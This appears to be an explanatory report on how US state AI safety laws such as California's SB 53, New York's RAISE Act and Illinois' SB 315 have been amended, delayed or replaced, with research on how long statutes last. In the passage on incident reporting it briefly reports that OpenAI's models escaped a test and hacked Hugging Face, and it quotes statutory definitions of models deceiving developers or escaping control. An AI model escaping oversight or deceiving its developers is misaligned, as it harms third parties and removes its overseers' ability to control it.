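# How durable are state AI safety laws? Amendment, repeal and federal preemption

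## Which state laws on AI safety exist, and what does it mean for one to last?

State AI safety laws are US state statutes that require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and to report serious incidents to the state. Three states have one. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025, and Illinois with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) in July 2026. Congress has passed nothing comparable. As of early December 2026, only the California law is in force. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, and the most demanding Illinois requirements begin a year later.

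SB 53 was California's second attempt at an AI safety law. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by state senator Scott Wiener, and convened a group of experts whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. The provisions Wiener left out of the new bill included a duty to be able to shut a model down completely (a "kill switch"), yearly outside audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. Legislators then dropped SB 53's plan for audits starting in 2030 and cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that describes the resulting approach as "very light-touch".

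Two of the abandoned provisions, the 72-hour deadline and the audits, reappeared in other states. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and a rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The rewritten version closely follows California's law but includes the 72-hour deadline. Illinois has both provisions. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the votes in Illinois were 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate.

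### What the three laws require

The statutes define their subject in almost the same words. The enacted California text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply to these large developers.

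The harm addressed is "catastrophic risk," meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The same definitions appear in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

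Each law centres on a "frontier AI framework" that a large frontier developer must write for itself and publish. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does then, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. SB 53 prescribes no particular standard for any of this, according to the California committee's analysis. The framework has legal force because another clause lets the attorney general seek a penalty when a developer fails to comply with it. A company can therefore limit its exposure under this clause by promising little, but it must do so publicly, and it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

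Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model and send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller frontier developers need only provide a much shorter report at release. No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

A law can stay in force and still fail to cover events that people expect it to cover. SB 53's duty to report incidents applies to all frontier developers, but few events trigger it. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with model weights, death or injury after a loss of control, or a catastrophic risk that comes to pass. The fourth is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic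 risk and outside a test designed to provoke the deception. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the hack, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and Wiener called that a mistake.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
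|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who has duties | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
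| Independent audits | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
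| Who sues for those penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Text | AGORA | New York State Senate | Illinois General Assembly |

The audit is the largest difference. An Illinois auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, must get access to unredacted documents, and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and transparency rules. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison of the three statutes by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, confirms that registration and whistleblower protection take effect in 2027 and the framework and audit duties in 2028.

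New York's RAISE Act can be expanded without a new vote more easily than California's SB 53. The last section of the rewritten RAISE article lets the new oversight office write rules and consider further reporting requirements, according to the New York State Senate text of the bill that Hochul signed. California's legislators removed a similar power over definitions from SB 53, so a state department can only recommend changes to them. New York has also begun to assign staff to its law. Hochul announced the oversight office's first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Registration opened on November 10, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

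Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together amount to a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models operate in all three states. If that is right, a requirement shared by several states would still bind developers if one state repealed it. For example, a company that persuaded California to drop the framework duty would still owe a framework in New York. The audit requirement lacks this protection because, for now, only Illinois has one.

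### Other state AI laws

Most state AI laws regulate something other than AI safety. California alone enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, including SB 53, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). ZwillGen (2025), another law firm, lists companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decision-making as the other main targets of state bills.

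The difference that matters for durability is who must comply. Laws on automated decisions bind employers, lenders, insurers and other businesses that use software to judge people, and the firms that sell it. Chatbot laws bind the companies that run chat services. Deepfake laws bind people who make or spread fabricated images and recordings and, in some states, the platforms that carry them. California's training-data law is the closest to SB 53 because it also binds developers. According to CalMatters, anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system released since the start of 2022 must post documentation about the data used to train it.

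These laws supply much of the evidence on how state AI statutes fare, because several are older and have already faced lobbying, delays and lawsuits. The best-known case is Colorado's law on automated decisions, which the legislature has since replaced. This evidence applies imperfectly to the frontier laws. A law on hiring software affects thousands of businesses in every legislator's district, many of which never thought of themselves as AI companies. The frontier laws cover a handful of very rich firms, most of which published safety frameworks before any state required it. That probably makes the frontier laws cheaper to comply with and gives legislators less reason to change them, though a handful of rich firms can also lobby more effectively than thousands of scattered ones.

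### What can happen to a statute after the governor signs it

The legislature that passed a law has the most ways to change it, and its amendments can add duties as well as remove them. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). A month later Newsom ordered a panel to consider a kill switch and independent audits, both of which had been in SB 1047 (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). He raised the kill switch again in a set of recommendations in November (LAist, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026).

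A legislature can also postpone a law's effective date, repeal the law, or replace it with another on the same subject. One bill can do several of these. New York's March 2026 act repealed the original RAISE text, put a new article in its place, and moved the effective date from 90 days after signing to January 2027. Lawyers call this a chapter amendment, a New York practice in which a follow-up bill makes changes agreed on when the governor signed the original law. Some laws contain a sunset clause, which ends them on a set date unless the legislature renews them. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act has one.

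Courts and attorneys general can keep a law from being enforced without changing its text. A court can issue an injunction, an order that forbids the state to enforce all or part of a statute, sometimes for years while a case proceeds. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act have severability clauses, so if a court strikes down one provision, the rest stays in force. An attorney general can also promise not to enforce a law, for instance while a lawsuit is pending or the legislature is rewriting it. Such a promise would matter a great deal in all three states, because only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. Private citizens who think a developer has ignored its framework cannot sue under these acts, though California lets employees sue if they suffer retaliation.

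Federal law can also displace state law, because it is supreme under the US Constitution. This is called preemption. It is express preemption when a federal statute explicitly displaces state law, field preemption when federal law occupies the whole subject, and conflict preemption when the state rule clashes with federal law.

A state AI statute can therefore be weakened or overridden at either the state or the federal level. The 110–0 vote in the Illinois House makes an early repeal in Springfield look unlikely, but it would not protect the law from an act of Congress. A legislature can also gut its own law even if Congress does nothing. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act a week after President Donald Trump signed an executive order that aimed to override state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted. According to Spangler, that order announced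 a task force to challenge state laws that conflict with the president's policy.

All three laws leave room for a federal rule. Under one clause, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, which would be true without the clause. A more useful provision lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal incident reporting standard that is equivalent to or stricter than the state's. A developer can then follow the federal standard instead, but a breach of it still counts as a breach of California law. New York has a similar provision. The Illinois version covers the whole act, but the federal standard must also require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. A federal law without audits would leave the Illinois duties in place unless Congress also preempted them.

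### Three tests of durability

Because a law can lose its force in so many ways, three tests are better than one for judging whether it has lasted. They are whether the law is still on the books, whether its main duties remain, and whether it is in force and enforceable, so that a company that ignores it today risks a penalty.

Suppose a state passes a law in 2027 that requires AI developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. A year later the legislature makes both duties voluntary. The only remaining requirement is to file a short form with the state, and the legislature postpones that until 2031. In 2029 the act is still in the state code under its old name, so it passes the first test. It fails the second because the framework and incident reports are now optional, and the third because nobody can enforce the filing requirement yet.

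| Event | Still on the books? | Main duties remain? | In force and enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Yes | Depends on the change | Usually |
| Delay | Yes | Yes | Not until the new date |
| Repeal | No | No | No |
| Replacement | Only the successor | Depends on the successor | From the successor's start date |
| Expiry under a sunset clause | No | No | No |
| Injunction | Yes | On paper | Not the parts the order covers |
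| Promise not to enforce | Yes | On paper | In force, but without penalties |
| Federal override | Usually | On paper | Not the parts that federal law displaces |

Most of these events leave the statute in the code, so counting only repeals will make state laws look more durable than they are. The second test requires judging which duties are the main ones. For these laws, the obvious candidates are the framework and the incident reports, plus the audits in Illinois. The baseline should be the law as the governor signed it, because what SB 53 lost in committee shows how hard such laws are to pass rather than how long they last. New York's law has two possible baselines, the December 2025 text and the March 2026 rewrite, and it looks less durable when measured against the December text.

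As of December 2026, SB 53 passes all three tests. The RAISE Act is law, with a framework duty and an incident duty, and it should meet the third test on January 1. Illinois is further behind than its effective date suggests, because its legislature has all of 2027 to weaken, postpone or drop the framework and audit duties before either binds any company.

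## What has happened so far to the AI laws that states have passed?

Legislators in four states have changed AI laws after the governor signed them, mostly before the laws had much practical effect. Colorado went furthest. It passed a broad law on AI in hiring, lending and similar decisions in 2024, postponed it in 2025 and replaced it in 2026. New York rewrote its AI safety law because the governor had agreed to sign it only on that condition. California and Utah made smaller changes to laws on identifying AI-generated content and on telling people when they are dealing with a machine.

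### Colorado: postponed, then replaced

Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 (SB 24-205), often called the Colorado AI Act, on May 17, 2024. The Senate had passed it 23–11 and the House 41–22, and the Senate then approved the House's version 28–7, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). LegiScan's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists nine sponsors, all Democrats.

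The act was meant to prevent discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. From February 1, 2026, developers of such software and the businesses that use it ("deployers") would have had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from that discrimination. According to the legislature's summary, most of the other requirements were steps that would earn a company a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care. For deployers, these steps included a risk management program, an impact assessment, a yearly review, notice to the consumer and an appeal to a human.

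Polis signed the act "with reservations." He wrote that discrimination law usually targets intentional conduct, while this act covered the results of using AI regardless of intent, and he asked legislators to reexamine that approach before the law took effect (Route Fifty, *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*, 2024).

Within a month, the law's sponsor had agreed to revise it. In a letter that the State of Colorado (2024) released on June 13, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez promised to change the law before it took effect and said they were open to delaying it. They wanted to limit the law to the riskiest systems, move the burden from small businesses that use AI to the companies that develop it, and rely on investigations after the fact instead of advance disclosure. They also proposed to treat the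 consumer's right of appeal as a right to complain to the attorney general. The letter gave companies good reason to doubt that the 2024 text would ever bind them.

Rodriguez's first attempt at a revision failed. He introduced SB 25-318 on April 28, 2025, nine days before the session ended. The bill would have removed the duty of reasonable care, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law*. It would also have delayed the most demanding requirements until 2027 and raised the threshold for exempting small companies from fewer than 50 workers to fewer than 100. Technology companies still opposed it, and a union lobbyist complained that they had already received 90% of what they wanted. On May 5 Rodriguez asked the committee to shelve the bill, and it did so by a vote of 5–2, according to KUNC's *Attempt to tweak Colorado's first-in-the-nation artificial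 intelligence law is killed* (2025). Later that day Polis, Weiser and four other Democrats asked the legislature to delay the law until January 2027, but too little time remained.

Legislators passed a shorter delay in an August special session. SB 25B-004 began as a rewrite of the law, but legislators could not agree on one and kept only a new start date, according to GoWest's *Colorado Special Session Adjourns After Six Days*. The bill moved the start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, as Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025) records. The Senate gave it final approval by 29–3, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Floor Vote* (2025), and Polis signed it on August 28. In the same session, a Senate committee rejected a bill to repeal the law by a vote of three to two, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25B-008* (2025).

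Rodriguez and his co-sponsors introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, 2026. The Senate passed it 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Its requirements begin on January 1, 2027, the month Polis and his allies had asked for a year earlier. No company ever had to comply with the 2024 law, which Rodriguez also sponsored and which he called "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

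The table compares the two laws. It is based on the legislature's summaries and two law firms' analyses, Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

| Requirement | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | Removed |
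| Risk management program | Deployers | Removed |
| Impact assessments | Deployers | Removed |
| Public statement on systems and risks | Developers and deployers | Removed |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Removed |
| Telling consumers they are interacting with AI | Yes | Removed |
| Technical documentation for deployers | Yes | Kept, in simpler form |
| Notice that software is used in a decision | Yes | Kept, with less detail |
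| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Kept |
| Human review of an adverse decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable, by someone who can override the software |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Required, with the main reasons | Kept, with a 30-day deadline |
| Contracts that shift liability for discrimination | No rule | Void |
| Chance to fix a violation before the attorney general sues | Legal defense for companies that find and correct violations | 60 days' notice in most cases, until 2030 |

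Lawyers disagree about how much the law's scope shrank. Davis Wright Tremaine calls it significantly narrower. Goodwin points out that legislators removed exemptions for banks and credit unions, and that the law now covers software that plays more than a trivial role in a decision, rather than only software that is a "substantial factor." The firm also expects many businesses to keep testing their systems, because they may need the evidence to defend themselves against discrimination claims under other laws. In its statement *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the privacy group EPIC objects that many likely users of such software remain exempt.

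Goodwin is probably right that the new law reaches some organizations that the old one left out, but the state can demand much less of them. For example, the attorney general can't penalize a bank under this law for failing to test its lending software. The 2024 law fails the second test of durability because its central requirement, the duty of care, is gone, though several consumer rights survive. Those rights are stronger than the 2024 letter suggested, because the new law includes both advance disclosure and human appeals, which the letter's signatories wanted to move away from.

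The new law's start date could also be delayed. The attorney general must adopt rules by January 1, and his October draft kept that start date. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, for a start date at least twelve months after the final rules, or a grace period. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and that statement does not bind it later.

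A court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI bars Colorado's attorney general from enforcing either the old law or its replacement for conduct up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was still suspended in early October. On November 20, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave January 1 as the compliance deadline. If the order still stands on that date, Colorado businesses will have legal duties that the state cannot enforce.

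### New York: rewritten as a condition of signing

New York's RAISE Act passed the Senate almost unanimously on June 12, 2025, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on it. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, and its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). In her December approval memo, Hochul made her signature conditional on the changes, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

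The legislature passed the rewrite it had agreed to within three months. The Senate passed it on January 28, 2026, the Assembly passed it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The December text was due to take effect on March 19, the ninetieth day after signing, so on a literal reading the original RAISE Act was in force for eight days, though companies already knew it would be replaced.

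The rewrite changed the law's approach as well as its details. The comparison below is between the bill that legislators passed in June (the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) and the final text (the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

| | Passed in June 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute costs | More than 10^26 operations, whatever the cost |
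| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output ("distilled" models) | Covered if they cost over $5 million in compute | Not covered as such |
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on compute to train frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Other frontier developers | No duties | Short report at release, incident reports |
| Harm addressed | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
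| Published safety document | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No prohibition |
| Records of safety tests | Detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | No such duty |
| State access to the unredacted safety document | On request | No such right |
| Report on each new model | No | Yes |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | No | Usually every three months |
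| Registration and fees | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders against a violation | Attorney general can seek one | Not mentioned |

The largest loss from the June text is its ban on using or releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that ban, the attorney general could have sued a developer for releasing a model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon, and asked a court to stop the release, even if the developer had published a thorough safety protocol and followed it. Under the final text, a developer is liable for penalties only if it fails to publish or file a required document, makes a misleading statement, does not report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The June definition of "deploy" also included a company's own use of a model, so the ban would have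 applied to some models that never reached the public.

The RAISE Act's duty to report incidents kept its 72-hour deadline but covers fewer events. The June text listed the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of technical controls, and a model acting without a user's request. Developers would have had to report any of these that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The final text copies California's definition, which usually requires injury or damage. The June text would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack by OpenAI's models, which California's law did not cover.

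In return, New York gained an oversight office with the power to write rules, a registration system, and regular information about models that companies use internally. The final law also gives new duties to developers below the revenue threshold, but the attorney general can seek the main penalties only from large developers, so the state has little means of enforcing those duties.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* concludes that the core transparency requirements remain largely intact. That is fair for the written safety plan and the incident deadline, but it does not account for the loss of the release ban, the only rule about what a company may do rather than what it must disclose. Cooley overstates the cuts by listing a yearly audit and whistleblower protections among the provisions that the rewrite removed. Legislators had dropped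 both in amendments before the bill passed in June, as MultiState explains.

New York's experience is weaker evidence than Colorado's that state AI laws are fragile. Colorado's legislators reopened a law that was already enacted, whereas New York's governor demanded the changes before signing. That makes the March rewrite closer to the last stage of passing the law than to a retreat from it, and counting it as an ordinary amendment would overstate the chance that New York changes the law again.

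### California and Utah: a delay and a narrower rule

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), passed in 2024, requires providers of widely used generative AI systems to offer a free tool for detecting AI-generated content and to embed data about its origin in what their systems produce. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 853, which both delayed and expanded the law. It moved the start date from January 1 to August 2, 2026. It also requires large online platforms to let users see whether content carries such data, and makers of cameras and recorders to let users embed it. According to Latham & Watkins, Newsom wrote that the original law presented "implementation challenges" and asked for follow-up legislation in 2026 before it took effect.

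Utah's AI Policy Act (Senate Bill 149 of 2024) took effect in May 2024. It requires businesses to tell consumers, if asked, that they are dealing with generative AI, and it originally required licensed professionals, such as doctors, to disclose this without being asked. A sunset clause would have ended the act in May 2025, but that spring legislators passed Senate Bill 332, which moved the expiry date to July 2027. They also passed Senate Bill 226, which limited the general duty to cases where a consumer asks clearly, limited the professionals' duty to high-risk interactions, and protected businesses whose AI system identifies itself as AI from the start.

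Utah's AI law had a sunset clause, so the legislature had to decide whether to keep it, and it kept a milder version. A sunset clause makes a law easier to end because opponents only have to block its renewal. In Colorado, opponents had to win a vote to end the law, and an outright repeal failed.

### Laws without changes so far

Neither California nor Illinois appears to have amended its AI safety law since the governor signed it. The changes to SB 53 that OpenAI and Newsom have suggested remain proposals. SB 315 in Illinois is only five months old.

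Texas passed the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (House Bill 149) in June 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. An earlier bill would have imposed duties similar to Colorado's on high-risk systems, but legislators dropped most of them before passage. The enacted law instead prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, encourage self-harm or cause certain other harms. It therefore avoids liability without intent, which Polis objected to in Colorado's law. The Texas law's stability so far is little evidence that it will last, because the legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years and the next one begins in January 2027.

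Connecticut's 2024 bill on automated decisions, which had inspired Rodriguez, stalled after the governor threatened a veto. The state has since passed a different AI law, which began to apply on October 1, 2026, according to Mills. Among other things, it requires employers to disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs. The law is too new to judge how durable it will be.

### How the laws score

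The histories above contain six changes to four laws.

| Change | When | Effect on balance |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, Senate Bill 226 (2025) | After the law took effect | Weaker |
| Utah, Senate Bill 332 (2025) | After the law took effect | Stronger, because it prevented expiry |
| Colorado, SB 25B-004 (August 2025) | Before | Weaker, because of the delay |
| California, AB 853 (October 2025) | Before | Mixed: a delay and new duties |
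| New York, RAISE rewrite (March 2026) | Eight days after the original start date, nine months before the new one | Weaker, with some new duties |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 (May 2026) | Before | Weaker, with some wider coverage |

Three of the six changes came before the law's start date, and New York's came before anyone expected to have to comply. Four weakened the law on balance, one strengthened it and one did both. None was purely a clarification, though Utah's narrower disclosure rule comes close. State AI laws seem most vulnerable between signature and start date, at least when the governor or sponsor has already promised to revise them.

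The next table applies the three tests of durability to seven laws as of early December 2026. The baseline is the text the governor first signed. For Utah and SB 942, the table covers changes through 2025.

| Law | Signed | Still on the books? | Main duties remain? | In force and enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah AI Policy Act | March 2024 | Yes, until July 2027 unless renewed | Partly | Yes |
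| Colorado SB 24-205 | May 2024 | No, only its successor | Partly; the duty of care is gone | No, and it never was |
| California SB 942 | September 2024 | Yes | Yes, with additions | From August 2, 2026, under AB 853 |
| Texas HB 149 | June 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Yes, with a new text | Partly; the release ban is gone | From January 1, 2027 |
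| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | From January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties in 2028 |

Six of the seven laws still exist, or five if New York's formal repeal of the original RAISE text counts as the end of that law. Only four have kept their main duties intact. Three clearly pass the third test, and SB 942 also passes if its August start date held.

The result depends even more on which laws are counted. Legislators have changed four of the seven since signing. They have changed all three of the laws signed in 2024, but only one of the three AI safety laws, or none if the baseline for New York is the March text that Hochul had insisted on. The share would probably be much lower across all state AI laws, because states enacted more than 100 in 2025 alone, according to MultiState, and many are narrow measures that few people have a reason to fight. These seven are the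 prominent ones, some partly because they were controversial, so four in seven is not an estimate of how often state AI laws change.

Age explains part of the difference. Utah's law was first amended after about a year, SB 942 after about 13 months and Colorado's law after about 15. SB 53 has not been amended in 14 months, and it has been in force for 11 of them.

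## How often do legislatures amend or repeal laws in general?

Legislatures often amend laws but seldom repeal important ones. Congress now amends federal statutes more than 8,000 times a year (Cross 2025, *The Amended Statute*). Between 1877 and 2012, it passed an average of about 1.3 major repeals per two-year Congress (Ragusa and Birkhead 2015, *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*). By that standard, the amendments to AI laws in California, Utah and New York are ordinary, but Colorado's replacement of a whole act within two years is unusual. Almost all of this research concerns Congress, and it gives no annual repeal rate for state laws.

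### Repeals in Congress

No government publication lists repeals, so the political scientists Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead compiled a list from old newspapers, reference books and histories. Their article counts 89 major repeals over 135 years, including those of the Chinese Exclusion Acts in the 1940s and several New Deal statutes in the 1990s. Their later book, *Congress in Reverse*, counts 111 over the same years, according to political scientist Eric Patashnik's review in Washington Monthly, *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020). The number of major repeals therefore probably depends a good deal on what researchers regard as major.

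Neither total shows how likely any one law is to be repealed, because that also depends on how many major laws there were. At 1.3 repeals per Congress, each law's yearly chance of repeal would be about 0.65% if there were 100 major laws and 0.13% if there were 500.

Ragusa and Birkhead also built a statistical model of when repeals happen, described in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws is as important as looking* (2015). Repeals were most likely when the majority party was ideologically united and had just returned to power after a long time in the minority. Each condition strengthened the effect of the other. For the Republicans who took both chambers in 1995 after decades mostly out of power, a one-standard-deviation increase in unity roughly tripled the predicted probability of a repeal (a 208% increase). For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous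 decade, greater unity made no difference.

Other conditions mattered less. Repeals became more likely as voters removed the coalition that had passed a law, and less likely when the House and Senate were far apart ideologically. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, and Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war. Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* found that one party's control of the presidency and both chambers only weakly predicted successful repeal.

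The risk of repeal rises for about ten years after the president signs a law and then drops sharply, according to Patashnik's review in Washington Monthly. Laws that one party passed alone are at greater risk than laws with support from both parties, even if the total number of votes is the same.

Repeal bills are also less likely to pass than other bills. Ragusa and Birkhead sorted every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years into repeals, amendments, reauthorizations, appropriations and new laws. After controlling for other features of the bills, they found that repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber. Ragusa argues that a repeal leaves legislators little to bargain over, because the only alternative is the policy that existed before the law. This fits what happened in Colorado, where a plain repeal failed in committee but a replacement that the two sides could negotiate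 passed almost unanimously.

Failed attempts at repeal can still weaken a law. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan 2025) identifies three major drives since 1900 to repeal domestic measures. Opponents of Prohibition won its repeal in 1933, 14 years after the states ratified it. Unions and their allies never managed to repeal the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 or its clause letting states pass right-to-work laws. Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017, but Congress cut the penalty for going without health insurance to zero. A study that counted only repeals would miss this change, which left one of the law's main duties without any force.

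### Amendments in Congress

Cross ran more than 700 searches of the Statutes at Large, the official record of federal laws, and found nearly half a million amendments since the country's founding. Congress made none through the 1830s but now makes 8,000 a year, so amendment is routine. That figure counts individual changes, and one act can make thousands of them, so it doesn't measure what share of laws lose an important provision in a given year.

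Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied why Congress leaves some major laws alone and soon changes others. They found that Congress was more likely to amend a law if it had passed under divided government, with different parties controlling Congress and the presidency, or when the House and Senate disagreed ideologically. Laws written by strong, unified coalitions lasted longer than those written by diverse ones. Later political conditions, court decisions and features of the law itself also affected the odds of amendment. Maltzman and Shipan reached the same conclusion about divided government in a later project for the National Science Foundation, according to the project's report on Grantome, a database of research grants.

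Their definition of an amendment includes changes that strengthen a law, so a law with a high risk of amendment may grow more demanding over time. This matters a great deal for California's SB 53, because the most prominent proposed changes to it would all add duties.

*The roots of legislative durability*, a doctoral dissertation, tracks all 268,935 provisions of federal law passed between 1789 and 2012 through the volumes of the United States Code, the official collection of federal statutes in force. The provisions that lasted longest had usually gone through several committees and a long debate, under rules that let members propose changes. Legislators had voted on them before the last moments of a session and kept unrelated matters out of the bill. Provisions also lasted longer when Congress already had experience with the subject. The dissertation concludes that varied information,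 deliberation and real compromise make laws last, whereas Maltzman and Shipan found that laws from diverse coalitions were less durable.

The two findings may be compatible, because the studies measure different things. Rivals who strike a bargain can both still want to adjust the details, which would lead to more amendments to the law as a whole even if most of its provisions survived. A law that one party forces through gives the other party a reason to repeal it. If this explanation is right, the 110–0 House vote for Illinois' SB 315 protects the law more against repeal than against amendment. The explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tests it directly.

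The dissertation's results are somewhat encouraging for SB 53, which followed a failed bill, a veto and an expert report. They are less encouraging for Colorado's new law, which legislators passed in under two weeks, though after two years of argument.

### How survival analysis works

Researchers study how long laws last using survival analysis, a method borrowed from medicine, where it measures how long patients live after a diagnosis or treatment. Its basic measure is the hazard rate, which here means the chance that a law still standing at the start of a year is amended, repealed or displaced during that year. Researchers can also calculate a separate rate for each of these events.

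If legislatures repeal 5% of the remaining laws each year, 95% are left after one year and 0.95 × 0.95, or 90%, after two. The share falls to 77% after five years and 60% after ten. In general, with a constant yearly hazard *h*, the share of laws still standing after *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*.

Actual hazard rates change over time. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year and then 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%. The share of laws still standing after five years is again 77%, but after two years it is 96% instead of 90%. If state AI laws follow the pattern that Ragusa and Birkhead found in Congress, where the risk rises for a decade, a law's survival through its first two years is weak evidence that it will last.

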